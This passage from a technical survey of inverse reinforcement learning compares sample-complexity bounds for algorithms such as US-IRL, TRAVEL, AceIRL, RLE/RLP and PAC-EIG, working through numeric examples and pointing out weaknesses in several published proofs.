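The algorithm that matches the lower bound, US-IRL (uniform sampling IRL), is simple and has no inner loop. In each round it queries every combination of state, action and step once and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. When its error bound is below ε everywhere, it stops and outputs the feasible set of the estimated environment, which it can describe as a list of linear inequalities.

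By the Lipschitz theorem, the set is accurate to within ε if every estimated distribution has a total error of at most ε/(2H). Estimating a distribution over S outcomes with total error η takes on the order of (S + log(1/δ))/η² samples. Setting η to ε/(2H) gives H²(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples for each state, action and step, and multiplying by SAH gives the order of the lower bound. Getting the sum S + log(1/δ) requires a fairly recent concentration inequality. An older one would give the product S log(1/δ), and the upper and lower bounds would not match.

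An algorithm can do this well without adapting to what it finds because, in the hard problems, any state-action pair could contain the exception or its own hidden pattern. The learner therefore can't safely sample any pair less than the others. In an easier environment, adapting could save many queries, but a minimax bound doesn't show how many.

### What the bounds give for a small problem

The preprint of the paper prints explicit constants. Its lower bound is

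(H³SA/(1024ε²)) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

and its upper bound is

(8H³SA/ε²) × (log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C),

where C is a logarithmic factor that depends on all the other quantities. Take a problem with S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 20 steps, and let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. There are 800 combinations of state, action and step, and C is about 14.6.

| Bound | Total queries | Queries per combination |
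|---|---|---|
| Lower | about 1.3 × 10⁵ | about 170 |
| Upper | about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | about 46 million |

A simulator that answers a million queries per second would take about a tenth of a second to reach the lower bound and ten hours to reach the upper one. The bounds differ by a factor of about 270,000, of which a factor of 8,192 comes from the leading constants and the remaining factor of 33 from the terms in brackets. The bounds grow at the same rate in S, A, H and 1/ε, up to logarithms, but they are too far apart for a practitioner to work out how many queries to plan for.

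Part of the gap comes from loose analysis. If the learner fixes its sample size in advance, a standard bound on the error of an estimated distribution lowers the upper figure to about 8 billion.

The lower figure also needs qualification, because the preprint proves the S term only for at least 16 states and 131 steps, and the example is too small. The hidden-action argument does apply, and its 180 hiding places at about 644 samples each require about 116,000 queries, so the lower figure is still roughly 10⁵. For large problems, the preprint's constant for the S term looks too high. It is printed as 1/5120, but the preceding step of the proof supports only about 1/2,600,000. This doesn't affect the order of growth. The published version states the lower bound without constants and restricts it to ε of at most 1/64. Its upper bound has a larger logarithmic factor, which would raise the example's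 upper figure to about 7 × 10¹⁰.

The lower-bound construction also extends to learners that collect data in episodes, if errors in hard-to-reach states are given less weight. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) bounds the Hausdorff distance for such learners when known features describe the environment.

### A weaker target that saves a factor of S

Two years earlier, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues had studied the feasible set with a less demanding criterion in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021). Their learner has simulator access to a source environment, where it observes a deterministic expert. It learns a reward for use in a target environment whose transitions it knows. Rewards are discounted by γ in the source environment and γ′ in the target.

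The criterion involves one pair of rewards instead of two whole sets. One reward comes from the true feasible set and could be the expert's own. The other comes from the estimated set and could be the output of an IRL algorithm. Each must have a counterpart in the other set that gives nearly the same optimal Q-function in the target environment. When the rewards have a fixed bound, uniform sampling meets this criterion with on the order of SA/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²) queries. This is linear in the number of states S, whereas the 2023 bound contains S² when S is large compared with log(1/δ).

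The weaker criterion needs fewer samples because it requires predicting the average next value under only one reward at a time. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of that prediction independently of the number of states. Strictly, the inequality applies only to values fixed before the samples are drawn, whereas a reward that an algorithm picks from the estimated set depends on those samples. The Hausdorff criterion avoids this problem because it covers every choice of reward. AceIRL, a later algorithm for learners without a simulator, also uses the weaker criterion.

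The 2021 result also depends on the strong assumption that every reward feasible in the source environment is feasible in the target environment too. The fork violates this assumption when the odds are swapped, because the left-room and habit rewards then favour different actions. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, because an expert's choice shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert's behaviour, the data can't guarantee that a learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one after any change in the transitions.

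The 2021 paper also introduced TRAVEL, an adaptive sampling algorithm. After each batch of samples, it computes which remaining errors could most affect a plausible policy in the target environment and uses the next batch to reduce them. It takes fewer samples of clearly bad actions. In a test with six states and ten actions, uniform sampling did better at first, but TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples uniform sampling needed.

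Another experiment compared TRAVEL with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions. The expert moved around a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the centre that usually made it bounce back. Cloning worked well when the target grid had the same obstacle but got worse as the obstacle became easier to pass. A reward learned with TRAVEL led to an optimal policy each time. The experiments used rewards that depend only on the state. This restriction excludes rewards like the habit reward and probably made transfer easier.

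### Choosing one reward from the set

An agent with an accurate estimate of the feasible set still needs a rule for choosing a reward to act on. If the estimate has error ε, any reward chosen from it is within ε of a truly feasible one, so the expert's policy is nearly optimal under the chosen reward. The chosen reward may still be far from the expert's own. Metelli and colleagues left open how their guarantee relates to the reward a particular rule selects.

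The selection rule can make a large difference in practice. In the 2021 paper, Metelli and colleagues combined TRAVEL with four selection rules on 200 randomly generated environments. Three came from existing principles, such as maximising the gap between the expert's action and the alternatives. The fourth picked a feasible reward at random. Random choice improved as the estimated set shrank, but it converged more slowly than the others and had trouble getting close to zero error.

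More varied demonstrations can reduce the need for a rule. At the fork, seeing what the expert does after the odds are swapped would separate the left-room reward from the habit reward. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* selects the transition probabilities for the expert's next demonstration that are expected to be most informative. Its error falls at a rate that depends on how many independent directions of the reward the demonstrations can identify, not on the number of available environments. The guarantee covers finite sets of small environments and rewards that are linear in known features. In an environment outside the set, directions that no demonstration tested can still cause error.

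When no further data are available, the agent has to decide under uncertainty. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing approaches into three groups. Best-case methods take any feasible reward and act on it. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the maximum loss over the feasible rewards. Average-case methods weight each reward and minimise the average loss.

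A simplified fork shows how these approaches differ. Let the reward be u for playing a at the fork and w for reaching the left room, with both between −1 and 1. Under the original odds, the expert's choice of a implies u + w/2 ≥ 0. We then swap the odds.

- A best-case method could return the habit reward (u = 1, w = 0) and play a, or the left-room reward (u = 0, w = 1) and play b.
- The worst-case policy plays a with probability 0.6. Always playing a could lose 1, and always playing b could lose 1.5, but this mixture never loses more than 0.6.
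- With equal weights on all feasible pairs, the average-case policy always plays a.

The average-case policy is easy to compute because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward. The agent can replace the set with its centroid, or centre of mass, and solve one ordinary planning problem. In the example, the centroid is u = 11/24 and w = 1/6. After the swap, a is worth 0.5 under this reward and b is worth 0.125. Worst-case methods can't use this simplification, and Lazzati and Metelli describe the worst-case optimisation problem as computationally hard in general.

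The centroid depends on the bounds placed on the rewards. If u must lie between −1/4 and 1/4, the centroid moves to about u = 0.04 and w = 0.46, and the best action after the swap becomes b. Without any bounds, the feasible set extends to infinity and has no centroid.

The usual choice gives equal weight to every reward whose components lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral choice is biased. Different policies are optimal on regions of different sizes, so some expert policies are more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. Their alternative rescales each region so that all have the same size. They derive formulas for the resulting centroids under three models of the expert: one that is exactly optimal, one that trades reward against randomness in its choices, and one that is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses better actions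 with exponentially higher probability. They also give an algorithm, with guarantees, that estimates the centroid from a fixed dataset of demonstrations without a simulator.

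## Exploring an unknown environment to learn rewards

Lindner and colleagues designed AceIRL for a learner that can run episodes in the environment but has no simulator. In each state it reaches, the learner sees an action that the expert would take there, chooses its own action and observes the next state. At the start, it knows neither the transitions nor the expert's policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

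The target is an estimated feasible set that is accurate enough for planning. For every truly feasible reward, the estimated set must contain a counterpart whose optimal policies in the estimated environment are at most ε worse than optimal under the feasible reward in the true environment. Every reward in the estimated set must also have a truly feasible counterpart for which the same bound holds. This is less demanding than requiring a small Hausdorff distance between the two sets.

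### From visit counts to a value error

AceIRL computes a confidence width for every state, action and step. The width limits how far an estimated reward can be from its true counterpart. If the learner has visited the combination n times and K steps of the episode remain, the width is

C = K · min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), where ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ).

The square root covers errors in both the next-state probabilities and the expert's action probabilities. The factor K appears because these errors multiply values, which can be as large as the number of remaining steps. At the fork, with δ = 0.05, the width stays at its maximum for about the first 150 visits. Reducing it to a tenth of the maximum takes about 23,000 visits.

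A width describes a single step, but a policy's value depends on the whole episode. AceIRL therefore adds up the widths backwards from the last step:

Eₕ(s, a) = min(K, Cₕ(s, a) + the expected value of max over a′ of Eₕ₊₁(s′, a′)),

where the expectation uses the estimated transitions and E is zero after the last step. This is the same backward pass that solves an ordinary RL problem, with the width in place of the reward.

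Suppose both actions at the fork have a width of 0.3, and the widths are 0.2 in the left room and 0.6 in the right. If the estimated odds are 3 to 1 that action a leads left and 3 to 1 that action b leads right, E is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6 for a and 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.8 for b. The simple version of the algorithm, greedy AceIRL, always takes the action with the largest E. Here it takes b, which usually leads to the right room, where the uncertainty is greater.

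The algorithm stops when 4E is at most ε for every action in the initial state. The factor of 4 comes from comparing the best policy under the true reward with the policy the learner would choose. For each of these two policies, the proof replaces the true environment and the true reward with their estimates, and each replacement changes the value by at most E.

The widths depend only on visit counts, so the expert's answers don't affect where greedy AceIRL explores. Lindner and colleagues point out that this version is essentially an existing algorithm for reward-free exploration.

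### Planning a batch of episodes

Full AceIRL makes two changes to this strategy. The first matters when the learner runs a batch of episodes before updating its policy. Greedy AceIRL would spend the whole batch on the part of the environment that looked most uncertain beforehand, even if a few visits would have been enough. Full AceIRL predicts how much a candidate exploration policy would reduce each width by adding the expected number of visits during the batch to n in the width's denominator. It then looks for the policy that leaves the least uncertainty.

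The other change uses the expert to rule out obviously bad policies, since a learner doesn't need to know much about what happens under them to plan well. After each batch, any IRL algorithm can pick a reward from the current estimated set. AceIRL then keeps only the policies whose value under this reward, in the estimated environment, is within 10εₖ of the best. Here εₖ is the largest total width along any policy that was still plausible after the previous batch. It starts at H/10, so every policy qualifies at first. The set shrinks as the estimates improve, and the proof shows that with high probability it never loses the policies that matter.

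Combining the two changes gives a min-max problem of finding the exploration policy that minimises the largest remaining uncertainty over all plausible policies. Searching over policies directly would be difficult, but the problem becomes convex when written in terms of visitation frequencies, which are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step.

- The frequencies of any policy satisfy linear equations, because the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of leaving it. Being within 10εₖ of the best value is also a linear condition.
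- For fixed widths, finding the plausible policy with the most uncertainty is therefore a linear program. Its dual is a minimisation with the same optimal value, so the min-max problem becomes a single minimisation.
- The predicted width is proportional to 1/√(n + expected visits), apart from a logarithm that the program holds fixed. This is a convex function of the frequencies.

The learner finds the frequencies with a standard solver, then divides each one by the total for its state and step to get the exploration policy. The program has at least SAH unknowns, and the learner has to solve it again after every batch. Lindner and colleagues list an efficient algorithm that avoids solving this program as future work.

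### The bound and the role of the gap

Lindner and colleagues state that both versions of AceIRL need at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² interactions, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound counts steps and comes from a bound of H⁴SA/ε² episodes.

The bound on the number of episodes greedy AceIRL needs comes from comparing a lower and an upper bound on total uncertainty. Until the algorithm stops, each episode's policy has a total uncertainty of at least ε/4, so T episodes have a total of at least Tε/4. The uncertainty at a given state, action and step shrinks like H/√n after n visits, so those visits contribute about H√n in total. At each step of the episode, the T visits are spread over SA state-action pairs and contribute at most about H√(SAT). Summing over the H steps gives H²√(SAT). This must be at least Tε/4, so T is at most on the order of H⁴SA/ε².

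Lindner and colleagues derive the same H⁵SA/ε² sample complexity for uniform sampling with a simulator, under the same criterion. So in their analysis, having to navigate to each state does not increase the worst-case bound.

Both results are missing a factor of S. Zhao and colleagues traced the error to the confidence widths, which are valid only for one value function chosen in advance. The widths have to hold for every feasible reward at once, which adds a factor of S, as it does for the Hausdorff distance. With the correction, AceIRL needs on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁵S²A/ε² steps. A smaller additional term grows as 1/ε and accounts for expert actions so rare that the learner might miss them. The simulator bound uses the same widths, so the comparison between the two still holds.

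For full AceIRL, Lindner and colleagues offer an alternative bound, which applies when it is the smaller of the two:

H⁴SA · ε′² / (g²ε²).

Here ε′ is the value of εₖ just before the final batch. The gap g is the smallest absolute advantage over all states, actions and steps, under the feasible reward closest to the estimate. If batches are short, ε′ can stay close to ε, and the bound becomes roughly H⁴SA/g², which no longer grows as ε shrinks.

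The gap helps because it limits how often a plausible policy can depart from the optimal one. A policy's total loss is the sum of the advantages it gives up, each weighted by how often it does so. If each departure adds at least 0.1 to the loss and a plausible policy's total loss is at most 0.2, the policy departs at most twice per episode on average. As the permitted loss falls, departures become rare, and uncertainty about where they lead matters less.

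The definition of g is a problem because the minimum includes the expert's own actions. Their advantage is zero under any feasible reward, so g is always zero and the alternative bound is infinite. Excluding these actions would make the gap positive for some rewards, but the proof needs every width to be smaller than a multiple of the corresponding advantage, and without these actions it would not account for the uncertainty that remains along the expert's own path. The intuition may well be right, but the theorem as stated guarantees no more than the bound without the gap.

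### Results in simulation

In their experiments, Lindner and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to find a policy with a normalised regret below 0.4, averaging over 50 random seeds. Normalised regret is the policy's loss divided by the difference between the best and worst possible values, so this threshold is loose.

The main test, Four Paths, has 41 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20. The agent starts at the centre of four corridors, each ten states long. One corridor ends in a reward of 1. Each action has its own probability, drawn at random between 0 and 0.3, of moving the agent in the opposite direction. Double Chain is a single corridor of 31 states with the start in the middle and the reward at one end. In both tasks, the batch-planning methods in the table used 50 episodes per batch. The three smaller tasks have between 6 and 9 states and a horizon of 10, with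 one episode per batch.

| Method | Four Paths | Double Chain | Random environments | Chain | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with a simulator | 1,900 | 1,980 | 22 | 78 | 43 |
| TRAVEL with a simulator | 1,560 | 1,120 | 27 | 76 | 35 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 23,640 | 22 | 161 | 45 |
| Greedy AceIRL | 24,180 | 16,240 | 23 | 153 | 46 |
| Full AceIRL | 10,780 | 11,580 | 21 | 142 | 48 |

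On the two larger tasks, full AceIRL clearly outperformed the other methods that did not use a simulator. The three exploration methods barely differed on the small tasks, since even random actions soon reach most of a small environment.

On Four Paths, greedy AceIRL did worse than random exploration, partly because it repeats the same policy throughout each batch. With 200 episodes per batch, it needed 52,000 samples. Full AceIRL needed 16,160, which is within the statistical error of random exploration, so its advantage on this task depends on updating frequently, which requires solving the convex program often.

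A simulator reduced the number of samples by a factor of nearly six on Four Paths, even though the worst-case bounds are of the same order.

The experiments test the exploration strategy but not the guarantee. The 10,780 samples are individual steps, which make up 539 episodes of 20 steps, so each of the four possible first actions got 135 visits on average. With the theoretical constants and δ = 0.05, a confidence interval on this task stays at its maximum width until about 200 visits. AceIRL's stopping rule would therefore not have certified any result at that point. The experimenters could tell that the policy was good enough because they knew the true reward.

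### Objections to the error criterion

The rewards AceIRL recovers may not stay within their bounds. AceIRL's proof repairs rewards as Metelli and colleagues do, keeping each reward's values and penalties but using the estimated transitions. At the fork, the left-room reward is 0 for playing a at the start. If the learner estimates that a leads left with probability 0.80 instead of 0.75, the counterpart gives 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, which is below the minimum of 0. The criterion needs bounds because multiplying a feasible reward by 1,000 leaves it feasible and makes every loss 1,000 times larger. Metelli and colleagues rescale the repaired rewards back into range, but AceIRL's analysis has no equivalent step.

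Zhao and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection by proving that the error is zero whenever the learner has the expert's policy right, however wrong its estimate of the transitions is. If two rewards in different environments have the same values and penalties, they have the same optimal policies, which are all the policies that avoid actions with a positive penalty. The transitions don't affect which actions these are.

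Their counterexample has two environments. In the true one, every action leads to state 1, which is also the initial state. In the estimated one, every action leads to state 2. The expert always plays the same action, and the learner knows this. Suppose there are no penalties, and at every step state 1 has a value of 1 and all other states have a value of 0. In the true environment, the formula then gives state 1 a reward of 1 at the last step and 0 at every earlier step. In the estimated environment, it gives state 1 a reward of 1 at every step. An agent in the true environment stays in state 1 throughout, so with a horizon of 20 it collects 1 under the true reward and 20 under the estimated one, yet AceIRL's criterion registers no error.

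Whether this matters depends on how the learner will use the reward. If it only has to act in the environment where it observed the expert, a policy with no loss is enough and the criterion is appropriate, though the learner could also have learned such a policy by copying the expert. If the reward must explain the expert's behaviour or guide an agent in a different environment, the counterexample shows that a perfect score guarantees very little.

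Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter criterion. It pairs the true and estimated rewards that have the same values and penalties, and requires each pair to give nearly the same expected future reward under every policy, averaged over the states that policy visits. Their algorithm RLE (Reward Learning with Exploration) first runs a reward-free exploration method to find a policy that covers the environment well, then estimates the rewards from data collected with that policy. For small ε, on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes are enough, the same as AceIRL's corrected bound for the weaker criterion. Every algorithm needs at least on the order of H³SA·min(S, A)/ε² episodes, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of H when there are at least as many actions as states.

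However, the theorem requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is less than 10⁻²¹ for 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. The result therefore describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero, but it gives no guarantee at any accuracy a user would ask for.

### Choosing where a noisy expert starts

AceIRL accepts an expert that randomises, but only among actions that are all optimal. Human demonstrators make mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q-function and β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. (This β has nothing to do with Komanduru and Honorio's margin.)

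*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the first guarantee for actively querying such an expert. The learner knows the transitions and β, so it has nothing to explore and only needs to limit how much of the expert's time it uses. For each query, it chooses a state and the expert demonstrates from there. The learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it after every demonstration. It aims to find a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ under the updated distribution, has a loss below ε relative to the best possible policy. Rewards are discounted by γ.

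The selection rule PAC-EIG uses expected information gain. In each state, every comparison between the action the learner would currently take and an alternative has one of three labels. The current action is correct if it is at least as good as the alternative, approximately correct if it is worse by less than ε(1 − γ), and incorrect otherwise. The learner doesn't know the true labels, but its distribution over rewards gives each possible label a probability. It queries the state where a demonstration would, on average, reveal the most about the true labels.

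The proof shows that useful queries can't run out too early. If no policy meets the target yet, there must be a state where the learner's action has a probability of at least δ/S of being worse than the best by ε(1 − γ) or more. The learner always plays the action most likely to be optimal, so there is also a reasonable chance that the action is right. The expert would choose its actions with different frequencies in these two cases, so observing it in that state yields at least

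δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S)

units of information on average. The total uncertainty about the labels is at most log 3 · SA(A − 1). Dividing this by the minimum gain bounds the expected number of queries.

For small ε, the bound grows as S²A⁷/(δβ²(1 − γ)²ε²). It depends on 1/δ, whereas most PAC bounds depend only on log(1/δ), and the exponent on A is very high. With 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion queries.

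In practice the learner needs far fewer queries. Bajgar and colleagues tested a 10-by-10 grid with random rewards and two possible starting states, where each query returned a single expert action. Their best method was a variant of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, which the theorem does not directly cover. After 50 queries, it had met the target at ε = δ = 0.1 and had no remaining loss, averaged over 16 runs. Unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as an older rule that queries the state where the learner's policy risks the largest loss. On an 8-by-8 grid where every state was an equally likely start, the new methods roughly matched that older rule.

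The guarantee does rule out a failure that affects some simpler rules. One such rule, which Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023, queries the states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One test environment contained a jail state that the agent could never leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks among them at random and remains unpredictable however often the learner asks. A learner using the rule queried the jail every time and learned nothing useful, whereas PAC-EIG found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

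### Choosing the environment for a noisy expert

Asking better questions in one environment can't remove all of the ambiguity in the reward. In the fork example, a reward of u for playing a and w for reaching the left room makes a better than b by u + w/2. We can estimate this difference from how often a noisy expert plays a, but more demonstrations only make the estimate of the same sum more precise. Swapping the odds changes the difference to u − w/2, so demonstrations under both sets of odds determine u and w separately.

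*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this idea to choose environments. In each round, the learner picks one environment from a finite set with known transitions and observes m expert trajectories there. The expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the learner knows the strength of this bonus. The expert's choices are therefore Boltzmann-like, but they also take its own future randomness into account. The learner aims to find a single reward that leads to a near-expert policy in every environment in the set.

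The strategy depends on how sensitive the expert's policy is to the reward. In a given environment, changing the reward in some directions alters the expert's behaviour a lot, while changing it in others has no effect. Demonstrations provide information only about the directions that affect behaviour. The learner keeps a running total of the information it has about each direction, and this total defines an ellipsoid that contains the true reward with high probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions the learner has tested often and wide in the others. The learner chooses the next environment to be the one where the expert's policy is most sensitive to reward changes in the directions where the ellipsoid is still wide.

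Calculating these sensitivities requires a rough estimate of the reward, so the algorithm begins with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments. After n rounds, of which the warm-up takes at most half, the loss in the worst environment of the set is at most on the order of

d* · d_U / (nm),

up to logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the set of environments can identify, and d* is a related quantity that allows for noise in the demonstrations. The analysis for cycling through the environments throughout has the number of environments in place of d_U, so active selection has the better guarantee when there are many similar environments.

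The loss falls as 1/(nm), so the number of trajectories needed to reach a loss of ε grows only as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². This is because the bonus for randomness makes the expert's policy change smoothly with the reward. Near the optimum, a small error in the reward then causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trajectories, so the loss shrinks as one over that number.

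The guarantee starts only after the warm-up, whose length grows with the number of environments and depends on the unknown reward. In the experiments, the warm-up took a third of the budget. Skipping it worked better, although the theorem doesn't cover that version. One test used sets of 10 environments, some similar and others very different, with 20 states and 5 actions each. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.126 without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, 0.196 for cycling throughout and 0.244 for IRL in a single environment. When all the environments differed from one another to the same degree, the choice of method mattered much less, and the loss was 0.029 without a warm-up and 0.032 for cycling.

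In another test, the learner chose among 100 mazes with randomly placed walls and three possible goals. Without a warm-up, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same.

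## Learning rewards from a fixed dataset

Some gaps in the data are permanent when no more can be collected. Zhao and colleagues give low rewards to whatever the data don't cover. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) instead works out which rewards the data confirm, rule out or leave open.

Zhao and colleagues consider a dataset of K episodes in which a behaviour policy chose the actions. At each state visited, the expert either names an action it would take or says whether it would ever take the action just played. If the expert produced the episodes, its own actions are the feedback. The bounds are on the number of episodes.

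### The reward mapping

Zhao and colleagues use the explicit formula for feasible rewards to define the reward mapping, a function that turns values and penalties into a reward. They let values and penalties be as large as the number of remaining steps. The mapping then produces every feasible reward between −1 and 1, and some larger ones, up to 3H in size. The mapping depends on the transitions and on which actions the expert takes, so the learner has to estimate it.

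To compare an estimated mapping with the true one, give both the same values and penalties and call the resulting rewards r̂ and r. Their distance under a policy π is

max over h of E|Vₕ(s; r) − Vₕ(s; r̂)|,

where Vₕ(s; r) is the expected future reward of π from state s, and s is the random state that π reaches at step h. The distance between the mappings is the largest such number over all allowed values and penalties. Unlike AceIRL's criterion, it registers errors in the transitions. It is also at least as strict as a Hausdorff distance built from the same comparison, because the Hausdorff distance lets each reward pair up with whichever counterpart is closest.

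A learner that can explore may aim for a small distance under every policy. This is usually impossible with a fixed dataset, so the offline guarantee covers a single evaluation policy, such as the expert's.

### Why the estimate must not be too high

A reward estimate can be a small distance from the true reward under one policy and still lead an agent to plan badly. Suppose the left-room reward is the true one at the fork, and an estimate matches it everywhere except that it assigns reward 1 to playing b at the fork. The expert never plays b, so the distance under the expert's policy is zero. Under the estimate, b is worth 1 + 1/4 = 5/4 and a is worth 3/4, so an agent that plans with the estimate plays b and loses 1/2 per episode. If the estimate had been too low for b by the same amount, the agent would have played a and lost nothing.

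Zhao and colleagues therefore require r̂ to be at most r for every state, action and step, which they call monotonicity. Let π̂ be the best policy under r̂, and write V for the value from the start of the episode. If r̂ is within ε of r under the expert's policy, then

V(π̂; r) ≥ V(π̂; r̂) ≥ V(expert; r̂) ≥ V(expert; r) − ε.

The first inequality follows from monotonicity, the second from π̂ being the best policy under r̂, and the third from the small distance. So π̂ is a near-expert policy under r. If the distance were small under every policy, monotonicity would be unnecessary, and the loss would be at most 2ε.

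The argument assumes that the agent can find the best policy for r̂ in the true environment. If the agent has only the dataset, finding that policy is itself an offline RL problem, with its own sampling error.

### Pessimism in practice

RLP (Reward Learning with Pessimism) applies a standard idea from offline RL, which is to assume the worst about anything the data don't cover well. It estimates the transitions and the expert's actions from counts, puts them into the reward mapping and subtracts an extra amount from each reward. For a state, action and step that occur n times in the dataset, this amount is roughly

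√(L · Var/n) + HL/n,

with a cap proportional to H. Var is the estimated variance of the next state's value, so the deduction is smaller when it matters little where the action leads. L is a logarithmic factor that makes the bound hold for every allowed value function at once. A grid fine enough to approximate them all needs on the order of (H²/ε)^S points, and the logarithm of this number is proportional to S.

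The only mistake the learner can make about the expert's actions is to miss one that the expert rarely takes. It then gives that action a penalty that should have been zero, which only lowers the estimated reward, so the deduction doesn't have to cover this mistake.

Pessimism can make the expert look slightly worse than it is. If the dataset has few examples of the expert's action and many of an equally good alternative, the expert's action gets the larger deduction, so the alternative ranks higher. The expert's policy is then only within ε of optimal under the estimated reward.

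### How well a dataset covers a policy

The number of episodes RLP needs depends on whether the behaviour policy goes where the evaluation policy goes. Let dₕ(s, a) be the probability that a policy is in state s and plays a at step h. The single-policy concentrability coefficient C* is an upper limit on

(1/HS) × the sum over h, s and a of dₕ(s, a) under the evaluation policy ÷ dₕ(s, a) under the behaviour policy,

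where 0/0 counts as 0. The word "single-policy" means that the data only have to cover one policy, not every policy.

In the fork example, H is 2 and S is 3, so HS is 6. Suppose we want to evaluate a policy that plays b at the fork and a in the rooms. The behaviour policy plays b at the fork one time in ten and otherwise plays a, so the ratio for b at the fork is 1/0.1 = 10. The evaluation policy reaches the left room with probability 0.25 and the right room with probability 0.75, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 for the behaviour policy, so the ratios for the rooms are about 0.36 and 2.5. The three ratios sum to 12.86, and dividing by 6 gives about 2.1. If the behaviour policy plays b one time in a thousand, the result is about 167. If it never plays b, the result is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for this policy.

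When the data come from a deterministic expert that is also the evaluation policy, every ratio is 1 or 0/0, so C* = 1 is enough. Zhao and colleagues use C* = 1 for expert data in general, but under their averaged definition, an expert that randomises among m actions in every state can have a coefficient as high as m.

### The bounds for RLP

For small ε, RLP needs at most on the order of H⁴SC*L/ε² episodes. To cover all rewards, L must be proportional to S, which gives H⁴S²C*/ε². Lazzati and colleagues also report this figure.

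The proof adds up the deductions that the evaluation policy meets in an episode. After K episodes, the dataset contains about K times dₕ(s, a) examples of each combination, with the probability taken under the behaviour policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the main part of the sum is at most

√(H · H² · L) × √(HSC*/K).

The factor H² bounds the variance of the next value, and the other H under the first root is the number of steps in an episode. The second root contains the coverage ratios. Setting the product equal to ε and solving for K gives the bound on K.

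The bound loses one factor of H if the evaluation policy is the expert's and all rewards are between −1 and 1, because the variances along a path then add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most about H². With full trajectories from a deterministic expert, the bound is on the order of H³S²/ε² episodes.

The general bound has another term, of order H²SC*/(Δε), which applies when the expert names actions instead of answering yes or no. Here Δ is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert plays any action. With 10 states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this term is the larger one only if Δ is below about 1/40,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

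The lower bound is on the order of H²SC* · min(S, A)/ε² episodes. The proof uses a pattern hidden in the transition probabilities of one action in one room, as Metelli and colleagues do for a simulator. Identifying the pattern takes on the order of SH²/ε² examples of that action. The behaviour policy picks the right room with probability 1/min(S, A) and then plays the action with probability 1/C*, so it needs C* · min(S, A) episodes per example on average. The bound contains min(S, A) because reaching each room from the starting state takes a separate action, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether S could replace this factor.

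When A is at least S, the two bounds differ only by a factor of H² and logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, they differ by a factor of 1,000, ignoring constants.

### Exploring first, then applying RLP

When the learner can explore, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm RLE reduces the problem to the offline one by choosing its own behaviour policy and running RLP on part of the data it collects.

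The learner explores the steps of the episode in order. At each step, it uses its current estimates to find a mixture of policies that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. The logarithm heavily penalises leaving any reachable state and action almost unvisited. The resulting behaviour policy has a coefficient on the order of A for all policies at once. Replacing C* with A in the offline bound gives RLE's bound of H⁴S²A/ε², with a guarantee that holds under all policies.

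The learner finds each of these mixtures by improving it step by step, repeatedly solving a planning problem in the estimated environment with high rewards for places the mixture rarely visits. For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a million episodes, the algorithm's iteration limits allow about 1.3 million such problems. Each is small, and the total is polynomial in S, A and H.

### Is IRL harder than RL?

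Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "no harder than standard RL" in the offline setting. They mean that RLP uses the same pessimism as offline RL, needs the same kind of coverage and has a similar bound apart from the factor L.

Offline RL with one known reward needs on the order of H³SC*/ε² episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues note that this rate has a matching lower bound. RLP's general bound is larger by a factor of HS. Some of this gap is unavoidable when S and A are both much larger than H, because the lower bound for IRL then exceeds the RL rate, which makes learning all the rewards provably harder than planning for one of them.

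The factor is smaller if the user needs only a few rewards. For a finite list of N candidates, L grows as log N, so a million candidates contribute only about 14. However, each candidate must be a set of values and penalties, and a user who starts with a reward can't generally compute the corresponding values without knowing the transitions.

The conclusion also assumes that the expert is optimal and gives feedback in every state in the dataset, and that there are few enough states to list.

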